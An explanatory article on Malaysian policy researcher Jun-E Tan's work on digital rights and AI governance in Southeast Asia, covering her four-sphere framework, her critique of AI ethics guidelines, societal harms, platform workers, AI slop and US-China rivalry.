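# Jun-E Tan on AI governance in Southeast Asia and the Global South

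## Jun-E Tan's career and her work on digital rights

Jun-E Tan is a Malaysian policy researcher who writes on digital rights and AI governance in Southeast Asia. She works in Kuala Lumpur as a Senior Research Associate at the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a policy think tank. She is best known for a 2021 report on AI governance in the region and for KRI's January 2025 study of Malaysia. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology, such as privacy, free expression and control over one's data. Tan worked on digital rights before she turned to AI, which helps explain her later arguments about AI.

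Most of her work concerns the eleven countries of Southeast Asia, which form the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc that works mainly by consensus and voluntary agreements. Under a 1976 treaty, its members also follow a principle of not interfering in one another's internal affairs. "Global South" is a looser label for the countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific that are mostly poorer and mostly use AI built elsewhere. It fits some Southeast Asian countries better than others. In *Can't live with it, can't live without it?* (2020), an article for the non-profit EngageMedia, Tan quoted a ranking of governments by their readiness to use AI, in which Singapore came first in the world and Timor-Leste 173rd.

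### Training and posts

Tan has a first degree in information systems engineering from Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman in Malaysia, a master's in public policy from the University of Malaya, and a doctorate in communication from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to the Khazanah Research Institute's profile *Jun-E Tan*. Her engineering degree is slightly relevant to her later work because one of her main findings about the activists she studied was a shortage of technical people. She has also worked on environmental and climate policy and on the social and solidarity economy, according to *Jun-E Tan*, a profile by the feminist network DAWN.

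For several years she was an independent researcher, and her main partner was EngageMedia. According to its *About* page, EngageMedia was founded in 2005 to build a platform for social-issue films from the Asia-Pacific and has since taken up digital rights. With the organization, she produced articles on AI and human rights, a 2020 series on AI ethics guidelines, and the 2021 report. The earliest publication on her KRI profile is an August 2024 discussion paper on how algorithms manage platform workers in Southeast Asia. She was still at KRI in June 2026, when the institute reported on her part in a roundtable in *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026).

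KRI's funding is relevant to interpreting Tan's work there. Khazanah Nasional, the Malaysian government's sovereign wealth fund, founded the institute in 2014, according to the directory On Think Tanks. The fund still counts KRI among its "dedicated philanthropic arms". It put RM330 million into training and community programmes through these arms in 2025, though Khazanah Nasional's *Khazanah Demonstrates Resilience in 2025 Amidst Global Volatility* (2026) gives no separate figure for KRI. In *How We Work*, the institute describes itself as independent and non-profit, and denies that political or financial interests guide its research. Khazanah Nasional also reports investing in Syntiant, an American AI company that then expanded in the Malaysian state of Penang. The fund therefore has something to gain when AI firms do well in Malaysia, while KRI advises on how tightly to regulate them.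 These facts do not show that the fund influences Tan's conclusions.

The Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) also separates its research from its commentary, though the two can overlap. Articles in its "Views" category are the reflections of individual authors, and KRI states that its commentaries do not represent its official views. In February 2025, the newspaper *Malay Mail* published an article on AI regulation by two KRI researchers, Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025). The note beneath it includes both the usual disclaimer and a statement that the authors adapted their views from KRI's own report.

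### What counts as a digital right

In December 2019 SHAPE-SEA, a regional programme for human rights research, published Tan's chapter "Digital Rights in Southeast Asia: Conceptual Framework and Movement Building". Activists used the phrase "digital rights" all the time, but Tan found only one comprehensive definition in the literature. It described digital rights as established human rights "as they are invoked in digitally networked spaces", and its author called it a work in progress. Other writers worked from lists of rights. One comparison of 30 charters of internet rights had found freedom of expression in 27 of them, privacy in 26 and access to the internet in 24, and some studies covered only the top two or three. Tan objected that this leaves the scope of the subject undefined, so that less popular rights are left out without anyone having argued that they should be.

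In July 2019 Tan held five focus groups and one interview with a total of 24 activists in Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok. Participants wrote on sticky notes what they thought digital rights were, grouped the notes by theme and then discussed them. The notes ranged from "Digital rights are human rights" to a right to seek joy and pleasure.

The useful disagreement was over the word "digital", which some groups treated as a synonym for "online". One respondent objected that a key card or a face scanner on an office door may never touch the internet and is still digital. Tan took two ideas from this. On one view the digital is a space, and digital rights are the old rights carried into it. On the other it is data that stands in for a person, and somebody who mistreats the data harms the person. Some of the notes fitted neither view, because they were about who gets to use the technology and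 who makes its rules. Tan ended up with four "spheres":

- **Conventional rights in digital spaces**, such as free expression, assembly, and freedom from violence and harassment.
- **Data-centred rights**, such as privacy, data security and freedom from surveillance. Malaysian participants worried about a plan to add people's mobile numbers to their national identity records, which would make it easier to build a profile of anyone.
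- **Access to the digital**, which covers usable services as well as a connection. Blind customers in Malaysia could not use cash machines, and banks were replacing human tellers with them.
- **Governance of the digital**, the right to take part in making the rules. Users had little say over how platforms ran, "short of boycotting the product", as one respondent put it.

In a case from one of the Malaysian groups, a woman received multiple death and rape threats online and went to the police. They first recommended that she log off, though the threats could endanger her whether or not she read them. When she decided to pursue the case, they told her to go through thousands of hateful comments and profiles herself and pick out the worst for them to investigate. The people who sent the messages threatened her right to live free from violence, which belongs to the first sphere. So did the police,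 by taking an online threat less seriously than an offline one. Logging off would also have kept her from exercising her freedom of expression.

Tan allowed that a right may belong to more than one sphere. Kathleen Azali of EngageMedia, who presented the framework to activists in *What are digital rights?* (2020), added that it was not the only valid one and that it rested on research in three countries. The framework is most useful when the spheres conflict, as they did with Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people without internet access a free connection to a few chosen sites. Philippine users could read headlines in their Facebook feed for free but had to pay to open the articles. Many read only the headlines, and sensational ones spread regardless of what the articles said. Judging Free Basics a success by the number of connections alone would overlook this problem.

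### Why there was no regional movement

Tan found very little regional campaigning on digital rights among civil society organisations, such as rights groups, unions and community associations, partly because of language barriers. One respondent lived in Thailand but didn't speak Thai, and could follow events there only through English summaries. Another contrasted the region with Latin America, where groups can organise across borders with far less translation.

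The participants agreed unanimously that ASEAN did not work as a platform for digital rights, because under its principle of non-interference any complaint goes back to the country it came from. Civil society groups had tried to engage with the bloc for more than a decade, with little result. The Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum was an alternative, but it lacked government participation. Southeast Asian officials who spoke there usually did so as individuals, whereas East Asian officials attended and defended their governments' positions.

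The movement also faced internal obstacles. Most advocates came from civil society and few had a technical background, so they could run workshops on digital security but could do little when someone attacked their systems. AI was one of the subjects they found difficult and rarely discussed. Funders paid for projects more often than for salaries and rent, and some grants in Thailand were too big for small organisations to manage. The groups could still mobilise people, and a petition against changes to Thailand's computer crime law drew more than 300,000 signatures. But many such campaigns raised awareness without changing policy.

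Tan concluded that many of these difficulties stem from the lack of a clear concept of digital rights, but that seems too strong. A shared framework might well help a group that works on online harassment see what it has in common with one that works on data retention. It would not remove the need to translate Thai, make ASEAN more open or provide money for wages. Her evidence fits better with the vague concept being one of several handicaps, and probably not the most serious.

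The recommendations Tan reported in the chapter came from the advocates. They wanted civil society groups to explain digital rights in terms outsiders would recognise, hire technical staff (perhaps pooled in a cooperative), and win over programmers, with Taiwan's activist hackers as the model. They wanted more cooperation across borders, partly because the region's governments were already learning authoritarian measures from one another. They also suggested using venues that activists had neglected, including national human rights institutions, trade negotiations and the bodies that write the internet's technical standards. They wanted funders to pay for running costs and simplify their reporting rules.

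The chapter is good evidence of what a circle of urban activists thought in 2019, but its findings may not generalise further. Tan picked Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines partly because most of her contacts were there. She names the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar as the most active countries, but this is based on one respondent's impression, and neither Indonesia nor Myanmar had a national focus group. Tan herself noticed that internet access hardly came up, and suspected that this was because she had held every session in a large, well-connected city.

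Later work supports what Tan's respondents said, at least about ASEAN. In 2025 five organisations, including EngageMedia, reviewed more than 16 ASEAN frameworks and documents to see how they treated digital rights. In their briefing, Oxfam's *Rights at the Core* (2026), they still found limited civil society participation in the major processes. The briefing is also the kind of joint regional research that Tan's respondents had asked for.

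### From digital rights to AI

Tan turned to AI in October 2019, when she attended Coconet II, a digital rights camp for about 120 people from across the region, and was drawn to the sessions on AI and data. Her notes, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, describe a session she co-hosted on the stories activists tell about privacy. The usual one is Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the state watches people in order to control their thoughts. Tan thought Kafka's *The Trial* was often a better comparison. Its hero faces a charge he knows nothing about, based on records he cannot find, in a system where his thoughts are irrelevant. She argued that many public and private uses of AI are similar, because people's data is used to make important decisions about them that they have no way to contest.

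She then wrote three articles for EngageMedia, aimed at civil society groups working on subjects such as poverty and public health. In the first, *Human Rights Concerns on Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2019), she pointed to a chart of 32 sets of AI principles from around the world, none of them from Southeast Asia. She also wrote that in some Asian countries, including Malaysia, being left out of the data can be a bigger worry than misuse of it, a problem that Western debates about privacy tend to miss. She added that start-ups that train their systems on American and British data get results that do not work locally.

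In her February 2020 article on economic and social rights, Tan weighed the harm of not using AI against the harm of using it badly. Credit scoring illustrates both. A lender that looks at many kinds of data may approve a poor applicant who has never borrowed, but it may also mark someone down for typing in capital letters because that correlates with default. Tan drew her worst examples from India, where errors in an automated welfare system had led to deaths from starvation. She acknowledged that well-known cases of AI harm had not yet surfaced in Southeast Asia, but she identified two weaknesses there that made such failures more likely: poor local data, and imported systems whose engineers may not know the region.

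The last article, which EngageMedia (2020) published that March, dealt with civil and political rights, for which Tan had local cases. In 2018 a Malaysian police unit for internet crimes against children showed a newspaper that it could locate people viewing pornography in real time, and that it had built a "data library" of them. Such surveillance threatens privacy, and Tan argued that other freedoms depend on privacy, since people who expect the state to be watching are slower to speak or to meet. She also used an index of AI surveillance that covered seven Southeast Asian countries, all of which had imported Chinese technology. She acknowledged that the index does not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, but thought that civil society might want to err on the side of caution in a region of mostly authoritarian-leaning governments.

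Tan expected deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to become indistinguishable from real footage, and cheap enough for any novice to make, within months. Her timeline was probably too short, though deepfakes did become more realistic and cheaper.

### Digital rights for a Malaysian public

By 2025 Tan was speaking to a broader audience. Sarawak Tribune's *Understanding AI's impact on our rights, daily lives* reported on her talk about digital rights and AI governance at the Sarawak Media Conference in Malaysia. She described the problems of AI as "a continuation and escalation" of earlier problems with internet freedom, and she kept her four spheres from 2019 but updated the issues in each. Conventional rights now included non-consensual deepfake images, alongside scams, cyberbullying and loneliness. Data-centred rights covered automated decisions about people and surveillance more powerful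 than before. Access now included knowing how to use AI, and governance covered the concentration of power and the Global South's struggle to take part in decisions.

Tan's advice was more practical than anything in the chapter. She wanted Malaysians to go beyond "AI literacy" and ask how AI affects them as consumers and citizens. She called for a registry of AI providers that could serve small businesses. Above all, she wanted a system for recording incidents. She said AI was already causing harm in various sectors, but nobody in Malaysia was recording it, so policymakers were working from imagined risks. Five years earlier, the same lack of records had led her to look to India for examples.

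She also told the audience not to be distracted by talk of superintelligence or sentient machines and to look at what AI was doing now, "without looking too far into the future". Starting with present harms makes sense for a country that has no record of them, but her advice is weaker as a claim about where the danger lies, and the newspaper doesn't report her arguing that the more distant risks are small. Patrick Then, who heads the Sarawak Artificial Intelligence Centre, told a panel at the same conference that AI was moving on every three weeks to three months. At that speed, a government that plans only for existing AI will often act too late.

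## Her critique of AI ethics guidelines and of rules built around individual harm

In 2020 Tan wrote a three-part series for EngageMedia on AI ethics guidelines, the non-binding lists of principles that companies, governments and other bodies issue for designing and using AI. She wrote that the more she read about them, the less she believed they would limit harm unless regulation or technical standards backed them up. She later made the related complaint that most legal protections depend on an individual who can show an injury, so they tend to miss damage to society as a whole.

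### What the guidelines contain

In the first part, EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*, Tan drew on four studies by other researchers rather than analysing the guidelines herself. Her figure of at least 84 guidelines comes from a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five were common: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Sustainability, dignity and solidarity were much rarer. Documents that shared a principle could still differ on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

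Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 guidelines and argued that the popular principles were mostly those that engineers can easily express in mathematics. A developer can measure whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another, but nobody can write a similar test for democratic control of AI, which very few of the guidelines discussed. Almost none discussed AI in connection with care, welfare or ecology.

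Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined the assumptions behind seven public statements of principle. One was that AI is coming anyway, so the only ethical question is how to build it well, not whether to build it. The statements also left ethics to experts, and covered a product's design but not the business behind it. In *Imagining the AI We Want*, an essay for the Indian organisation IT for Change, Tan gave facial recognition as an example. A company can make its software less racially biased without anyone asking whether it should be used for mass surveillance.

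In the series, Tan makes a fairly mild claim about who writes the guidelines, saying that "most of these ethical guidelines analysed are built in the West". She reports Jobin's finding that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia are underrepresented, and notes that the only Southeast Asian document in the survey was a discussion paper from Singapore. On whose concerns are missing, she cites Hagendorff's point that mostly men have shaped the debate, and Greene's that people outside the expert circle "have AI happen to them".

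Tan makes the stronger claim in her IT for Change essay, where she says that most guidelines come from "small and privileged groups of AI experts in the Global North", reflect those groups' priorities and include little or no input from the people affected. In a footnote, she adds that rich countries can contain a "South" and poor countries a "North", so she means power as well as geography. In the survey she quotes, private companies issued 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%, but these figures don't show whom they consulted. Her own list of prominent examples includes the Beijing AI Principles. The milder claim is well supported, but she doesn't really demonstrate the stronger one, although it is plausible.

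### Guidelines in practice

In the second part, EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice*, Tan asked whether the guidelines achieve even their narrow aims. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had listed five ways an organisation can have ethical principles and still behave badly. It can choose principles that fit what it already does, make a show of ethics for publicity, or cite its principles as a reason not to regulate it. It can also move dubious research to a country with weaker rules and bring the results home, or take less care where it faces no consequences for carelessness.

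Tan thought that exported research and lower standards abroad should worry Southeast Asians most. Her example of lower standards was the treatment of content moderators in the Philippines, who worked for low pay in toxic conditions as contractors for platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. She had found no obvious case of exported research, but she thought Malaysia's weak data protection made one conceivable.

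She then turned to developers. A survey of 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had "almost zero" effect on their decisions. In another study, researchers interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, most of whom could not recall specific wording from their company's code but said they followed it. The law, company norms and the client's wishes set the limits of their work. Research on ethics staff at Silicon Valley companies found that the companies put profit before ethics when competitors ignored ethics.

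Tan concluded that the guidelines had limited substance and "a high possibility of being used mainly as window dressing", while drawing attention away from law. There is decent evidence that guidelines change little, although the studies are small, the professional code was not specific to AI, and Tan herself says that the research is mostly Western. There is less evidence that they hold back legislation. Tan relies on Rodrigo Ochigame for this claim. Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, argued that technology companies used academic work on AI ethics to lend credibility to their lobbying against restrictive laws. Even if he is right about the companies' aims, that does not show that the guidelines held back legislation.

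### From guidelines to law in Europe

In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which Tan mentions in her essay as a prominent example of AI ethics guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI, in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages, and its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles. The guidelines may have done little to change how companies behaved, but they did not stop the EU from legislating and probably made it somewhat easier.

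Tan's position is compatible with this. In her essay, she borrows a three-stage account of how norms develop: a group agrees on them, they become law, and they may eventually acquire constitutional standing. She objects that small elites dominate the first stage. In the last part of the series, EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI*, she also accepts Floridi's view that self-regulation can help where no law exists or where a law needs ethical interpretation. So she objects to guidelines as a substitute for law, and the European case doesn't refute that objection.

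Tan's series mostly treats government and company guidelines alike. It arguably should have separated them, because a government that intends to legislate can use guidelines as a first draft of the law, while a company can use them to try to avoid legislation.

### Other ethical traditions

In the last part, Tan surveys several existing traditions and identifies what they have in common: a different idea of what makes someone a person, and more attention to context and relationships. She does not propose a new framework, although the title of this part might lead a reader to expect one.

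Sabelo Mhlambi, then at Harvard, criticised automated decision-making using ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, a system can be wrong because it excludes marginalised people from its design, worsens existing biases, ignores how people depend on each other, turns their data into a commodity, or concentrates data and resources in a few hands. A credit-scoring system could pass every test of fairness and transparency and still be wrong for the last two reasons.

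She takes her Confucian material from Pak-Hang Wong, who sees ethics as a constant balancing of obligations within social roles, with no final answer. She also cites Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thinkers who would treat AI as kin, and the Lakota practice of considering a decision's effects seven generations ahead. She leaves open how the indigenous cultures of Southeast Asia might contribute something similar. *Kampong Ethics* (2022), from Singapore Management University, is one attempt to do this. It takes the solidarity of the kampong, or village, as a model and would place decisions about AI design and regulation within communities.

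An ethics of relationships is not necessarily kinder. Confucianism's five relationships include those of ruler and minister and of husband and wife, and in this tradition a person who neglects the duties of their role falls short as a human being. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes similar worries about ubuntu, including Mensah and van Wynsberghe's African feminist argument that patriarchal readings of it can keep women marginalised. Tan wants relationships to be inclusive and respectful to everyone. The traditions don't guarantee this, and her standard seems to come from the human rights she started with.

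The IT for Change essay contains more proposals. Tan wants people to treat AI as a means and not an end, to judge it by its effect on relationships, and to govern it through institutions in which the public takes part, from city level upwards. Treating AI as a means has the clearest practical consequences, because a government would have to state its goal, check whether AI can achieve it, and keep the option of not using it. She cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that AI was good at tasks such as recognising faces, but that using it to predict social outcomes, such as who will reoffend, was "fundamentally dubious".

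### Harm to society

The idea that relationships matter became the basis of Tan's later work on regulation. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) had divided the harms of AI into individual, collective and societal harms. A harm here is a wrongful setback to somebody's interest. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person it misidentifies suffers individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour it is used on. Everyone, including people the cameras never scan, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the damage to that interest is societal harm.

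Smuha argued that laws that rely on individual complaints will often fail to protect such interests. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may find their loss too small to be worth a lawsuit. They may also have consented in exchange for a service. Consent is a particular problem because one person's data can help a company target someone else who never consented.

Tan (2023), in *Visualising societal harms of AI*, accepted this but thought Smuha had left the difference between collective and societal harm unclear. She proposed picturing society as a network, with people as dots and their relationships as lines. Individual harm affects one dot, and collective harm affects a group of dots. Societal harm damages the lines, including those between people who have not been directly harmed. Her example is political advertising on climate change in Europe, which reached young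 people far more than older ones. If the generations see different versions of reality, they may trust each other less, even though no individual has grounds for a complaint.

Tan's drawing works well for polarisation and trust, but less well for the rule of law, one of Smuha's main examples. When officials approve an algorithm's decisions without understanding them, they weaken a public institution, and the network Tan draws includes only individuals. Also, a broken tie is not always a harm, since a worker may be better off without an abusive employer. Smuha's definition accounts for this with the word "wrongful", but Tan's drawing has no equivalent. The advertising example is also partly speculative. The researchers showed who saw the advertisements, and Tan writes that the effect on social ties "presumably" follows.

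Measuring societal harm and finding someone responsible for it are harder problems, as Smuha acknowledges. It may appear years after people start using a system, and build up from many uses that are each fairly harmless. It may come from several components, departments or companies acting together, with no single culprit. Smuha's solution is to borrow from environmental law:

- Developers and users of risky systems would have to publish impact assessments, and the public could comment on them.
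- A public agency would monitor the effects of AI on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
- Anyone could challenge a public body's unlawful use of AI without first proving a personal injury.

Duties that apply in advance make it less important to prove afterwards who caused what. To measure abstract interests, Smuha suggests breaking them into parts, as existing indices of the rule of law do. She admits that this is harder than measuring an oil spill. Tan calls Smuha's proposals useful, but the biggest gap in Tan's own argument is that she offers no measure and no rule for assigning responsibility.

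Smuha also assessed the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. She welcomed its public enforcement, but objected that its ban on manipulative AI required physical or psychological harm to a person, and that it gave citizens no right to complain to the regulator. The final Act lets anyone complain. But Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 analysis from Sweden's trade agency, concludes that EU rules still focus on technical risks, illegal content and identifiable individual harm, and largely fail to cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. This conclusion broadly supports Tan and Smuha, though it may be slightly too harsh, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate.

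Tan made the same case at the International Legal Conference on Online Harms in 2024. Khazanah Research Institute's *Beyond Individual Harm* (2025), a short summary of a clip from her talk, reports her warning that current protections centre on individual rights and overlook threats to democracy, the rule of law and equality. It mentions "mechanisms to safeguard societal interests" but doesn't name any.

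### Drivers and the apps that manage them

In 2024 Tan and Rachel Gong, a colleague at KRI, applied the idea to drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps. *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia*, their April article for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on existing studies, surveys and news reports and reports no original fieldwork. *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations*, a peer-reviewed discussion paper they published in August, covers the same case and presents the same three findings.

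Under algorithmic management, software does much of a manager's job. On the Grab app, it matches drivers with passengers, sets the fare and monitors the journey. This makes the service efficient and lets new drivers start easily. Drivers did well while the platforms were short of them. Once the platforms had too many drivers and needed profits, they raised commissions and cut incentives.

Tan and Gong first describe how the apps isolate workers. Drivers meet a stranger on each trip and find it hard to build up regular customers, so they depend on the app for the next job. They also have little contact with managers or other drivers. Many have responded by organising. A researcher estimated in early 2020 that greater Jakarta had more than 5,000 driver communities of 10 to 100 members each. These communities help after accidents, raise money and share information.

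The apps also change what workers, firms and the state owe one another. Platforms call drivers "partners" and so need not give them a minimum wage, paid leave or notice of dismissal. In Malaysia, drivers who are not employees cannot form a union. Governments negotiate labour standards with employers and unions, and they cannot do so if no firm admits to being the employer and the workers have no union.

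Finally, the apps concentrate power. The platform has data on the whole market, while drivers see only what the app shows them, and the platform can change the pay structure without consulting anyone. Drivers who object have few options. One Malaysian driver spent more than two and a half years in litigation to get her account back. In a 2021 survey, 94% of Malaysian respondents named Grab as their preferred ride-hailing app, which leaves drivers with little choice of platform.

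The algorithm may not be responsible for all of this, since a firm with human dispatchers could also call its drivers partners. Tan and Gong concede that business decisions and algorithms are hard to separate, that some drivers prefer flexible work, and that much work in the region was already informal. They also cite researchers who think the Indonesian company Gojek made collective action easier by giving motorcycle taxi drivers a "pseudo-employer" to bargain with. Tan and Gong see the Jakarta communities as compensation for isolation, but drivers who have built thousands of mutual aid groups are clearly not that isolated.

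The best evidence against the algorithms themselves concerns their secrecy. Drivers who don't know how the app assigns work stay on call for long hours. Some complain that the app sends them fewer jobs as they get close to a bonus, but they have no way to check whether it does.

Tan and Gong want governments to regulate the platforms and their technology, whereas past rules have mostly dealt with drivers and vehicles. Chinese rules in force since 2022 made food delivery companies register their algorithms, and the companies reported giving riders more time per order. Tan and Gong also like the EU's practice of imposing stricter duties on the largest platforms. Both measures avoid the problem of identifying who is responsible, because one company runs each algorithm. Malaysia has since passed the Gig Workers Act 2025, which the policy institute ISIS Malaysia (2026) calls an important first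 step with significant gaps.

### AI slop

Responsibility is much harder to assign for "AI slop", the subject of Tan's three essays for KRI in October and November 2025. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content that looks convincing until someone examines it closely. Unlike with disinformation, its maker may not care whether it is true. Tan (2025) gives examples of its scale in *AI Slop I*. Spotify, which has a catalogue of 100 million tracks, removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. Amazon has had to limit authors to three books a day. One entrepreneur boasted of diverting 3.6 million views from a rival website by copying its structure and filling the copy with 1,800 AI-written pages.

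People make AI slop mainly because it makes money. Platforms have mixed incentives, since slop can hold users' attention or drive them away. Meta launched a feed of AI-generated videos, while the music service Deezer said it would label AI tracks and limit their reach. Tan's second essay deals with consumers and creators. A study described in UF Innovate's *"AI Slop" Hurts Consumers and Creators. But High-Quality AI Could Help Both* suggests that slop hurts both groups, but that both could benefit as the tools improve.

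In the last essay, *AI Slop III*, Tan (2025) returns to Smuha and to harmed relationships, with a worry that better tools would not remove. She worries less that people will believe falsehoods than that they will stop believing anything they see or read. They would then fall back on their existing biases and lose the shared facts that public debate needs. She cites a study of 50 elections in 2024 that found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of them and classified 69% of the 215 incidents as harmful, though these figures don't measure trust. More recently, AI-generated posters from almost all the parties flooded social media during the Johor state election in Malaysia, according to The Star's *Navigating the AI slop* (2026).

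Tan's other example is science. She follows Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without a matching rise in breakthroughs. AI now makes papers even easier to produce and adds subtle errors that reviewers struggle to catch. Since Kapoor and Narayanan made their case in April 2025, AI has made important discoveries of its own, so its overall effect on science looks better than it did, though the burden on reviewers remains.

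She also warns of "model collapse", in which AI models trained on the output of other models gradually get worse, losing rare material first. The experiments she cites involved indiscriminate training on such output, whereas companies can filter their data or license human work. Tan doubts that licensing deals will cover enough of it, but she says in the same essay that the leading models have kept improving so far.

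Not everyone accepts the comparison with pollution. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that slop has a social function because people want more content than humans can supply. *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026) replies that this argument neglects the social and technical setting of slop. Tan's distinction between dots and lines is useful here. A viewer can enjoy a fake video and suffer no individual harm, while a million such videos make real footage less credible. It is still uncertain whether this is happening on a large scale, and Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) includes a research agenda on the open questions.

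Tan recommends labelling AI content, spending more on detection, teaching the public to check facts, and adopting "AI use guidelines or regulations". Her support for guidelines is slightly surprising given her earlier criticism of them, though her work on Malaysia also came to support some voluntary rules. She mentions a study of thirty AI policies at American universities, which found that they left responsibility to individual researchers. In 2020 she had criticised ethics guidelines for leaving it to individual developers.

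## Her 2021 report on AI governance in Southeast Asia, and what ASEAN has done since

A government can impose duties on AI companies only if it has some power over them, and Southeast Asia imports most of its AI from the United States and China. Tan addressed this problem in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia*, which EngageMedia published in December 2021. She asked how civil society could take part in AI governance or otherwise help keep AI safe, according to EngageMedia's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*. She interviewed AI experts and academics who worked on governance, human rights and technology. She used the interviews to identify the weaknesses that keep countries from benefiting from AI on their own terms, and made recommendations for policy and advocacy.

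Her 2019 chapter had relied on activists, so the 2021 report drew on interviews with a different group. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people in the field thought, but they can't show how much AI the region's governments were using or how much harm it was doing.

### A region that uses AI made elsewhere

Tan's central claim is that Southeast Asia is at a disadvantage in governing AI because it has historically consumed technology rather than provided it. She discussed this in a podcast for EngageMedia and argued that governments should look at the mechanisms they already control.

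*Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) gives the fullest account of why consumers have less power. The Carnegie Endowment published it on the same day as Tan and Gong's article on drivers. Anthony, Sharma and Noor point out that whoever builds an AI system decides what it should optimise, which tests it must pass and how many errors are acceptable. The developers of a system that screens for tuberculosis, for instance, must choose whether to risk alarming healthy patients or missing sick ones, and a country that imports the system inherits their choice. The system may also not work there. When Tanzania wanted to use AI to decide which roads to repair, it found that existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads, while more than 95% of its own were partially paved dirt roads. Its government had to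 work with scientists to build a new dataset.

Someone in Southeast Asia who complains about an algorithm may reach an employee who can do nothing about it, because multinational companies often keep their policy and responsible AI teams at headquarters, while their regional offices handle sales and operations. Governments also have reason to be cautious about strict rules, which might drive away investment they badly want.

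A government that imports its AI can still regulate it. The European Union gets much of its AI from American companies, yet it passed the AI Act. Companies put up with European rules because they want access to a large, rich market. Southeast Asia has more people than the EU, but they are poorer on average and live under eleven separate legal systems. The region's small AI industry is probably less of a handicap than its governments' difficulty in acting together and enforcing the laws they have.

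The region has also become more than a consumer of AI since 2021. In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia, according to CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*. Developers have released language models for the region, such as SEA-LION and SeaLLM. The data centres and models give governments a bit more to bargain with, though a foreign company that owns a data centre still decides what to run in it. Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (June 2026) still described the United States and China as dominating AI development.

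Data protection law is the clearest example of an existing mechanism in Tan's writing. Some of her interviewees said that companies would exploit people's data with or without foreign involvement, because the region's data protection rules were weak or missing. Two local cases are decent evidence for this. In early 2021 the Singaporean government admitted that police could use COVID-19 contact tracing data in criminal investigations, and after a public backlash it limited this to serious crimes. Grab, whose drivers have many complaints about its algorithms, began in Malaysia, as Tan and Gong note. Replacing foreign companies with local ones would not have protected Grab's drivers or the people whose contact tracing data police could use.

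Tan advised civil society groups to join larger networks, at home and abroad, and approach policymakers together. She also wanted them to do more research and collect people's experiences of AI. This is sensible, but it requires staff and funding, which activists had told her in 2019 they lacked.

### Between China and the United States

Tan expanded on the report's geopolitical analysis in two articles. In the first, EngageMedia's *Geopolitics of AI*, she compared the risks of depending on each power. By 2019 China had invested an estimated $79 billion in its Digital Silk Road, which builds digital infrastructure abroad. John Hemmings, a security scholar in Hawaii, said China's strategy was to sell technologies such as smart cities, ports, payment systems and communications networks in bundles that lock customers into an environment shaped by the Chinese state. Observers feared that China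 would be able to read or disrupt other countries' data traffic. In a 2021 survey of 1,032 people in Southeast Asia, 49.1% named China as the most influential political and strategic power, and 88.6% of those were apprehensive about it.

Tan argued that most of these worries also apply to the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were routinely collecting emails, chats and photos from companies including Google, Facebook and Apple. American platforms also make money by holding people's attention, which favours sensational and divisive content. She thought it was increasingly untenable to present the rivalry as one between liberal democracy and digital authoritarianism.

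Her comparison is a useful corrective, but it combines two kinds of evidence. Snowden's files documented what American agencies had done, while the case against the Digital Silk Road was largely about what China could do with its access. A government choosing between suppliers would therefore need to know more than Tan's article covers, including which data each supplier can reach and what its home state can legally demand. The difference in evidence doesn't make Chinese infrastructure safer.

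The second article, EngageMedia's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*, discussed digital colonisation, a term some scholars use for the way companies and states extract data from vulnerable people and use algorithms to exploit them. Tan's interviewees did not favour it as an overall framework for Southeast Asia. They agreed that the outcomes were similarly extractive, but thought a focus on national sovereignty obscured how states and markets work together and against each other.

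Tan conceded in a footnote that this was partly a disagreement about words. The scholars she cited were not writing about national sovereignty either, and defined the Global South by vulnerability rather than geography. Her interviewees had mostly taken "colonisation" to mean one country deliberately exerting power over another, so they were rejecting a cruder theory than the one in the literature. Their practical point is still valid, because it is about who would be protected. One interviewee opposed laws that keep data inside a country's borders, arguing that local control is not necessarily better, and wanted individuals or communities to own their data. In a region with several authoritarian governments, this is a serious objection to treating national sovereignty over data as protection.

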